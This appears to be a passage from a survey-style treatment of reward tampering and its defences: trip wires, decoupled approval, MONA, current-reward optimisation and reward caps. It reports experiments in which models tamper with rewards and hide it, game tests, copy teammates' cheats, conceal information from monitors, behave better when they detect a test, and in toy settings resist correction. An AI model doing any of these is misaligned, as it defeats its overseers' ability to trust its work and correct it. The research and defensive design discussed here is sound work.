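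The nearest equivalent to a clean sandbox is a second person who sees the final answer but not the conversation. This person isn't exposed to flattery or pressure from earlier messages, but still reads text that the agent wrote and may not know enough about the user's situation to judge it. For some tasks, asking the user again a month later, when the advice has succeeded or failed, gives better evidence. But this delays the reward, and by then much else has affected the result.

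### Dispositions that outlast the training environment

The defences described so far control which rollouts earn reward. Developers then use the trained policy outside that environment, often with weaker graders or none. The outcome there depends on the agent's disposition, meaning how it tends to behave in circumstances its training did not include.

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) summarises the curriculum experiment by Denison and colleagues mentioned earlier. The curriculum first rewarded a model for echoing users' political views, and later for altering a checklist so that unfinished work appeared finished. The researchers then gave the model access to a version of its own code, including the reward function, a setting it had not been trained in. It tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the tampering in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful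 never tampered in 100,000 trials. Given that sample size, its true rate is probably below 0.003 percent, compared with 0.14 percent for the curriculum-trained model.

Training against sycophancy substantially reduced the tampering, but standard harmlessness training made no significant difference. Anthropic stresses that the setup was artificial, because the researchers deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model it was in training, and gave it a hidden scratchpad for its plans.

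In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic ran an experiment closer to ordinary training. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on coding environments that Anthropic had used to train its real models. Once the model was cheating in more than 2 percent of rollouts, its scores for misaligned behaviour rose on all six evaluations. It cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage code, although the training had rewarded neither. In a comparison run, the researchers penalised cheating in the same environments.

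They reported three remedies. Preventing the cheating prevented the generalisation, which is another reason to isolate the grader. More varied safety training also helped, whereas training on ordinary chats had produced a model that behaved well in chats but worse as an agent. The third remedy was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but it no longer learns that it is a model that breaks rules, and most of the wider misalignment disappears. Inoculation is useful against hacks that nobody has found, but it leaves the reward wrong, so the agent still doesn't learn the task.

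Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tentatively proposes a related approach in *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*. If flawed training is going to teach an agent some bad motivation, developers could try to make the most likely one a harmless desire for reward, designed in advance. They would accept an agent that wants reward in order to avoid one that wants something worse.

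**Seeking reward without cheating.** An agent can also acquire an unwanted disposition in an environment with no faults. Suppose one policy repairs the date library because the user wants it repaired, and another repairs it because it expects the grader to reward the repair. If the grader always rewards what the user wants, the two policies behave identically. They receive the same rewards, so training does not favor the first, and an overseer that reads the code they write finds nothing to flag.

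*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to tell such policies apart. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what graders prefer. To measure it, the researchers make two copies of a model and fine-tune each on a different set of invented documents. One set implies that graders prefer one kind of behaviour while another authority, such as the developer's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other set reverses these preferences. Both copies then do the same task. Putting the beliefs in training documents instead of the prompt makes the model less likely to see the setup as a test.

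In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to edit a certain file, and then finds that it can finish the work only by editing it. The Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, in *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), reports the results for a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3:

| What the documents taught the model | Broke its promise |
|---|---|
| Graders reward finishing the task, leadership values honesty | 87% |
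| Graders reward honesty, leadership values finishing the task | 9% |

The model did what the grader favoured in about nine cases out of ten, whichever behaviour that was. The odds of a broken promise were $0.87/0.13 \approx 6.7$ in the first copy and $0.09/0.91 \approx 0.1$ in the second, a ratio of about 68. The second copy's 9 percent rate of broken promises would look reassuring in an honesty test, but the same model broke most of its promises when it held a different belief about its grader.

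These checkpoints came from capability training, before any safety training, so the figures do not describe a released product. Apollo Research reports that the tendency to side with the grader rose during training. *你的AI在干活还是在刷分？* (钟, 2026) adds that the difference between the copies stayed near zero throughout when the documents set users against developers and left graders out. If so, reinforcement learning made the model more sensitive to graders specifically, not to authority in general.

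The finding may not hold for all models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on a different model with different training, so it hardly refutes the o3 result. But it counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning with automatic graders produces reward-seekers.

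**Cheats that spread between agents.** An agent can pick up a cheat by seeing another agent's work, without earning any reward for it. Hu and colleagues trained four open-weight models with a grader that had known faults. For example, a submission could include a configuration file that made failing tests appear to pass. Only to check the results, the researchers used a stricter grader that ran the submitted function in a separate process and compared the outputs itself. All four models learned to cheat. Two of them left the cheat out of their written reasoning or presented it as legitimate in about 30 percent of cases, and the other two did so in nearly all cases.

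Hu and colleagues then gave other agents some of the cheating model's submissions as examples from a teammate. The examples came from other tasks, and these agents had not trained with the faulty grader. The table gives the share of their own submissions that cheated when the examples used the configuration file:

| Agent that saw the examples | 3 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% |
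| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

GPT-5.5 was capable of copying a configuration file, so its low rate suggests that developers can train agents to resist such examples. Code review by the same agent or a separate one also reduced the number of cheats in the final work, though separate reviewers rejected some genuine solutions.

Rejecting a cheat does not necessarily stop others from copying it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents in all. Nearly all agents copied a teammate's cheat when it was labeled as accepted, and most still copied it when it was labeled as rejected. In another test, agents who had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record of teammates' work. Seventy percent of them cheated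 again, compared with 32 percent of agents who had seen no earlier work.

The second figure is high because Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, which some may have read as permission. But the difference between the groups came from exposure alone. An overseer that sets a cheat's reward to zero should therefore also keep the cheat out of any workspace or record that other agents can read.

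### Reading the cheating rates

Developers and outside testers measure how often finished models cheat, partly to learn whether defences and training have worked. The security startup Gray Swan launched a public comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. Its cheating rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

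The table combines rates from the tracker with others from the same test that Faisal and the Ukrainian site InternetUA, in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), report:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
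| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Differences this large are unlikely to come from sampling error, and they show that current training does not inevitably produce frequent cheating. The low figures are harder to interpret, because an average of 0.8 percent could mean that an agent cheats in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. If training then used that scenario with 16 attempts per group, about 97 percent of the groups would contain at least one attempt that cheats.

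The rates also depend on what the testers count as cheating. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told an OpenAI Astra model that the test would measure "your ability" to play chess against a strong program. The model used a chess engine in all 20 attempts and never disclosed it in its final output. Hoang then defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out by its own thinking, and the model used the engine in none of five attempts. With only five attempts, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 45 percent. But the drop is large enough to suggest that the model had read the original wording differently from the testers, though its failure to disclose the engine is harder to excuse.

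Asking models whether they cheated is not a reliable alternative. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most did not admit it.

A low rate is also less informative if the agent behaves better because it knows it is being tested. In November 2026, peralice ran two Anthropic models in an environment with a tempting shortcut (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). In half of the comparison, the prompt began with "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

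| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating by about four-fifths and barely affected the earlier model. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days and the tests are expensive to run. The work also covers only one environment. peralice chose this line because it was the most telling of the changes tried in an earlier post. The post was first called "Fable 5.2 is Very, Very Paranoid", but after a reply from Tim Hua, peralice changed the title and wrote that the claim might not be true.

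The experiment also leaves open what the model did with the line. It may have behaved well because it expected to be watched, or it may have taken the line as a hint about what the user wanted, much as the Astra model seems to have done with Hoang's definition. And being told about a test differs from recognising one. If Fable 5.2 sometimes recognised the test without the line, the 34 percent mixes two kinds of rollout. Let $r$ be the share in which it recognised the test, and suppose it then cheated as rarely as when told. Its cheating rate $p$ in the remaining rollouts satisfies

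$$0.34 = r \times 0.07 + (1 - r) \times p$$

With $r = 0.4$, $p = 0.52$, which is close to Fable 5.1's rate. The value of $r$ is a guess, but the calculation shows that recognition alone could account for most of the apparent improvement between the two models.

Anthropic has measured something like $r$ for another model, Claude Mythos 5.2. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company examined the model's internal state in its automated behavioural audits and found that in 43 percent of the transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 percent. cheema objects that the company published little about the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether the audits make the model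 look slightly or much better than it is.

Training may itself encourage this recognition, because a policy that learns to work out what its grader rewards benefits from noticing when it is being graded. 钟 reports that the share of cases in which the model said it seemed to be in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during the o3 training run.

### Trip wires

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed trip wires as a more direct way to learn whether an agent would tamper if it could. A trip wire is a plausible weakness that designers deliberately leave in the system and monitor, so they can stop the agent if it exploits it. Amodei and colleagues expected trip wires to detect reward hacking but not fix it, and warned that a capable agent might recognize a trip wire and avoid it while doing less obvious harm.

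In the date task, the designers could leave a writable reward.txt in the agent's container while sending the real score through a protected channel. Writing to the file would not change the real score, so training would not reinforce it, but any attempt would show that the agent was willing to forge its score. A program can detect the write, so a trip wire like this needs no judge.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) applies the same principle to existing command-line tasks by planting hacks that a program can detect. Efroni uses them to measure how often frontier models cheat and to test whether warnings in the prompt prevent it. Some warnings don't describe the planted hack, which makes them a more realistic test, since developers can't warn an agent about a fault they haven't found.

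Rare tampering requires many trials. At the rate in Anthropic's 2024 experiment, about one in 730, an agent would need roughly 2,200 opportunities for a 95 percent chance of being caught once. Test recognition is a worse problem because more trials do not solve it. Suppose the designers think it equally likely that an agent would tamper or would not, and they run enough trials to catch a tampering agent 95 percent of the time. If nothing happens, the probability that it would tamper falls from 50 to about 5 percent. Now suppose there is an 80 percent chance that a tampering agent has learned to recognise this kind of trip wire and always avoids it. The trials then catch such an agent only 19 percent of the time, and if nothing happens, the probability falls only to

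$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.81}{0.5 \times 0.81 + 0.5} \approx 45\%$$

A triggered trip wire is still strong evidence in either case, provided that the instructions made clear that the action was forbidden.

Using a trip wire in training can weaken it. If designers penalise agents for triggering it, the agents may learn to avoid trip wires instead of learning not to tamper, as happened with the monitors described earlier. Even a trip wire with no penalty becomes less informative over a long training run, because an agent that gains nothing by writing to reward.txt may stop only because the tampering doesn't work. Trip wires meant to measure an agent's disposition to tamper should therefore differ from those it met in training, and their results should not be used to compute the reward.

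Trip wires should also look like ordinary faults. In peralice's larger set of planted temptations, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5.5, although their rates were identical in Gray Swan's test. But when peralice gave Fable 5.2 a speed task from Terminal-Bench 4.0 whose grader had real flaws, it did much of the work outside the part of the program that the grader timed, and tuned its code to the test data. peralice concludes that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. Designers who find such a flaw could keep a copy of the faulty grader as a trip wire and use a repaired one to compute the reward.

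## Removing the incentive to tamper instead of the opportunity

Isolation leaves an agent's motive for tampering in place. The alternative, which Everitt and colleagues prefer, is to change what the agent maximises, or what training reinforces, so that the agent would gain nothing by tampering even if it had full access to its reward function.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

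An agent that plans ahead compares imagined futures. In the usual objective, the reward function in force at each future time scores the state at that time. For an agent planning at time $k$ in an episode that ends at time $m$, the total is

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t)$$

Changing $\Theta_t$ is therefore one way to raise the total. Current-reward optimisation replaces the future settings with the present ones:

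$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007 for programs that can rewrite their own code.

In the grid of rocks and diamonds, a standard agent changes the faulty starting settings and collects everything. Those settings give +1 for each rock and −1 for the diamond. An agent that judges plans by the starting settings scores this plan 1, because it collects two rocks and one diamond. Collecting only the rocks scores 2, so the agent has no reason to change the settings. But those settings still reward rocks, and the designers want diamonds, so the outcome depends on whether the agent lets the user correct it.

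After a correction, the agent follows the new settings, so it might push rocks into the goal area for several steps and then push them out again. An agent that foresees this change will resist correction. It predicts that once corrected it would collect the diamond, which its present settings score at −1, so it walks around the user and collects rocks. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can avoid this problem by planning as if its present settings would guide all its later actions. A correction then changes nothing in its plan, so it doesn't avoid the user. It gets corrected and collects the diamond.

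Designers who expect to make mistakes should prefer the agent that ignores future corrections. Its indifference also means, however, that it won't protect its reward function from accidents or make a detour to be corrected. Everitt and colleagues also describe agents that try to learn the intended reward function and treat corrections as evidence about it. These agents seek correction, but one of them might even interrogate the user to get more information.

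The results for current-reward optimisation depend on assumptions about the reward function:

- It is private, which means that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If other people could read it, the agent might change it to persuade them that it will cooperate.
- It is state-based, so the reward for a future state depends on that state and not on the settings in force at the time.
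- It is uninformative, meaning that its settings carry no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent might change a setting to learn something from the user's reaction.

An agent that foresees corrections needs all three assumptions and still has a motive to preserve its present reward function, while an agent that ignores corrections needs only the first two and has no motive to influence the function. The privacy assumption can easily fail in software. For example, if the date library's human programmers also use its test script, editing the script changes what they do next.

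None of this prevents input tampering, since an agent can keep its reward function intact and still tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. Everitt and colleagues suggest computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from the camera image. An agent that taped up the pictures itself should still believe the goal area is empty. The reward function would have to interpret those beliefs correctly, which is hard when they are numbers inside a neural network.

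### Decoupled approval

Decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues tested in REALab, works with ordinary neural-network training and needs no explicit model of the future. A supervisor accounts for an action's long-term consequences when scoring it, so the agent can maximise this score, called approval, one step at a time.

Approval alone doesn't remove the incentive to tamper. If an action corrupts the feedback channel, the score for that action arrives through the channel it has just corrupted. A supervisor could score each action before the agent takes it, but the agent would then have to wait at every step. Decoupled approval avoids the wait:

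1. The system draws two actions independently from the agent's current policy.
2. The agent takes one of them, $a$.
3. The system asks the supervisor how good the other action, $k$, would be in the same situation.
4. Training uses the answer to make $k$ more or less likely, and learns nothing about $a$.

Suppose an agent repairs the date library half the time and tampers with its scores the other half. Repairing deserves a score of 1. Tampering deserves 0 but adds 100 to the next score that arrives. If the system requests a score for the action the agent takes, repairing gets 1 and tampering gets 100, so training reinforces tampering. If it instead requests a score for an action chosen independently of the one taken, the extra 100 appears in half of the scores for each action. Repairing then averages 51 and tampering 50, so repairing keeps the 1-point lead it deserves.

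The general proof is short. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the true approval of action $k$ in state $s$, and let $c$ be the corruption, which depends on the action taken but is the same for every question. Training changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in proportion to the observed score times $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$, the direction that makes $k$ more likely. The average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]$$

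The last term splits into a product because $c$ depends on $a$, and $a$ and $k$ are independent. Its second factor is zero, because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1:

$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The corruption cancels on average, leaving only the true approval, but it still adds noise to each update. In the example, it would take about 20,000 questions about each action for the lead of 1 to reach twice its standard error.

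The proof fails when the corruption depends on the question. Uesato and colleagues call an action self-aggrandizing if it raises the scores for questions about itself. Suppose tampering adds 1,000 to the score, but only when the question is about tampering. If the agent tampers with probability $p$, questions about tampering get an average of $1000p$, and questions about repairing get 1. Training favours tampering once $p$ exceeds 0.1 percent. Below that it favours repairing, so $p$ shrinks further. Uesato and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that their guarantee holds when such actions are rare enough. A lasting self-aggrandizing change would be worse, because a single success would distort every later answer.

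A forged score that replaces the real one is less harmful if it is the same for every question. The agent then learns nothing from the affected training steps, but they don't train it in the wrong direction. If the forgery is permanent, the agent stops learning.

In the REALab experiments, Uesato and colleagues compared agents that asked about the action they took with agents that asked about an independent one. They used both policy-gradient training, which adjusts the policy directly, and Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action:

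| Training method | Question concerns | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | Action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient | Independent action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Q-learning | Action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning | Independent action | 12% | 11.9 |

Decoupling cut tampering by more than half in both cases. The 6 percent rate equals the isolated agent's, even though the decoupled agent could move the blocks that carried its feedback. The Q-learning version also needs a correction for how often the system requests feedback on each action. Without it, tampering rose to 19 percent.

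Much of the improvement came from one-step training on approval, even without decoupling. The standard agent tampered in 78 percent of episodes, and one-step training reduced this to 18 or 26 percent. Those agents had no reason to look for blocks, but they threw one when they came across it on the way to the apples, then went back to collecting apples.

The approval scores came from a network that Uesato and colleagues had trained with the true, isolated reward. The experiment therefore shows that good judgement can still be useful when it is sent through an insecure channel, but someone has to provide that judgement. Providing it would be harder for a human supervisor than giving ordinary feedback, because they would have to rate actions without ever seeing the results.

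### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, applied one-step training to language models at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up a later one and neither would earn the reward alone. MONA chooses each action $a$ in state $s$ to maximise

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will prove. Rewards from later steps never count towards an earlier action, so training gives the agent no reason to set up a hack that pays off later. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step.

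Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the two language-model environments, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards also reinforced earlier actions.

In the first environment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked whether the tests were correct but not how much they covered. Ordinary training taught the agent to write the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, the test used a list that was already sorted, and the code returned its input unchanged. With MONA, writing easy tests did not increase the reward for the test-writing step. The code scored lower on the agent's own tests and higher on hidden tests than under ordinary training.

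The second environment had the model summarise a loan application and then decide on it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. With a reward of 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most

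$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

Ordinary training exceeded the honest maximum, which MONA roughly matched. The ordinarily trained model wrote gloomier summaries for English applicants than for otherwise identical Welsh ones, and the monitor detected almost none of this. It is less clear that the monitor caused the concealment, because in one run the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid the information in the tone of its summaries.

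The third environment is a small grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in. In data that Farquhar and colleagues released, agents with ordinary training did this 91.5 percent of the time. MONA agents never did, and they performed the intended task 99.9 percent of the time. The overseer's forecasts in this comparison were perfect, because the researchers computed them from a policy that already behaved as intended.

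MONA stops working if the approval depends on what actually happens. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model make the decision from each summary and used the result as the summary's approval. The hack returned because the agent learned which tone would sway the frozen model.

The restriction also limits what an agent can learn. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had great difficulty learning such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks. In the test-writing environment, the agent could still write code that listed the expected outputs one by one. The researchers consider MONA probably unnecessary for current systems and recommend more monitoring first.

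*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a small follow-up, tested an imperfect overseer by replacing the perfect forecasts in the camera grid with simple classifiers trained on examples. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time, and Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it is weak evidence of how learned approval would hold up under full training.

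### Long rollouts of language-model agents

Coding agents now train in nearly the opposite way, because a single reward at the end of a rollout reinforces every action in it, including an early edit that raises the reward only when the tests run. To use MONA, designers would have to score each command without looking at the test results. If each rollout contained 50 commands, the roughly 64,500 rollouts in one of LEGO-RL's main training runs would need more than three million judgements. Only a model could supply that many, so the method would rely on a learned overseer at every step.

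Designers would also give up much of their best evidence, the hidden tests, which are imperfect but check what the code does. MONA would let them influence only the final step. This might not matter much for the date library, where a judge can see why an agent would read the parsing code first. But a judge might never approve a long reorganisation of a large program, because its benefit appears only at the end.

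Step size is another difficulty. One-step training doesn't discourage a coding agent from forging its reward with a single command if the forged reward arrives immediately. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate, while Uesato and colleagues see such powerful actions as a reason for decoupling. Decoupling could work for judgements of individual commands, since a language model can easily propose a second command that nobody runs, but it can't work for tests, because a test result applies only to the code the agent wrote.

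The usual training algorithm doesn't have the model score imagined futures, and it reinforces whatever reward it receives. Designers can still implement current-reward optimisation by keeping the reward function that existed before the rollout and using it to grade the finished work. For example, replaying a coding agent's patch in a new sandbox with the original hidden tests computes $R(S_t; \Theta_k)$ even if the agent has changed $\Theta$ in the meantime. This is the most practical form of current-reward optimisation for coding agents. It is a kind of isolation, and it works only if the agent cannot reach the stored tests.

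Farquhar and colleagues also warn that a model could carry out multi-step hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged, for instance because of a character it acquired in other training.

### Protecting the computation and lowering the motive

Holtman (2021) argues in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* for using both approaches on the same agent. His example is a hypothetical, highly capable agent that plans with a learned model of the world and earns reward for making paperclips. A sensor counts the paperclips and sends the number to the agent's computer. The agent could increase its reward by making more paperclips, altering the sensor, or writing a larger number into the computer's memory. If it could write in a number as large as $10^{10000}$, even a 1 percent chance of success would give it a higher expected reward than making as many paperclips as it could.

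Holtman therefore caps the reward at $M$, a high estimate of what the agent could honestly produce in one step. If a reward one step later counts for $\gamma$ times as much, with $\gamma$ below 1, no plan can be worth more than

$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t M = \frac{M}{1-\gamma}$$

With reward capped at 5,000 per step, an agent that makes 4,000 paperclips per step without tampering already earns 80 percent of the maximum. If a failed attempt at tampering would leave it with no reward, tampering is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 80 percent.

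The next layer is a set of burglar-alarm sensors around the counter and the computer. If they detect an intrusion, the agent receives a penalty of $\beta B$, where the designers choose $\beta$. Suppose the agent has a plan that would escape detection 99 percent of the time. With $\beta = 200$, its expected penalty is at least $0.01 \times 200B = 2B$, twice the most the agent could gain by tampering.

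If the penalty is very large, the agent may divert resources to fortifying the protected zones and harm bystanders in the process. Holtman's alternative is a honeypot, a button in a separate zone that gives more reward than $B$. An agent that has found an easy way past the sensors should go for the button first, and pressing it triggers a shutdown. This works only if the agent doesn't try to disable the shutdown beforehand, which other parts of Holtman's design are supposed to ensure. Holtman accepts the remaining risk that an incorrect world model leads the agent to damage the computer anyway.

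Holtman's measures reduce an agent's incentive to attack the isolation boundary but don't replace it. The sensors, their data links and the computer all still need protection. The other methods need a boundary too, because each relies on code that an agent could damage by accident. In decoupled approval, this code draws the second action, and in MONA it cuts off later rewards. But the boundary can be weaker if it only has to withstand accidents and occasional exploration, rather than an agent trained to break it.

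Coding agents' rewards are already capped, because they are usually 0 or 1. An agent that reliably repairs the date library gains nothing by forging its score. But if an agent solves a task honestly only 2 percent of the time, a forgery that works half the time earns 25 times as much reward on average, so the cap does little to reduce the incentive to tamper.
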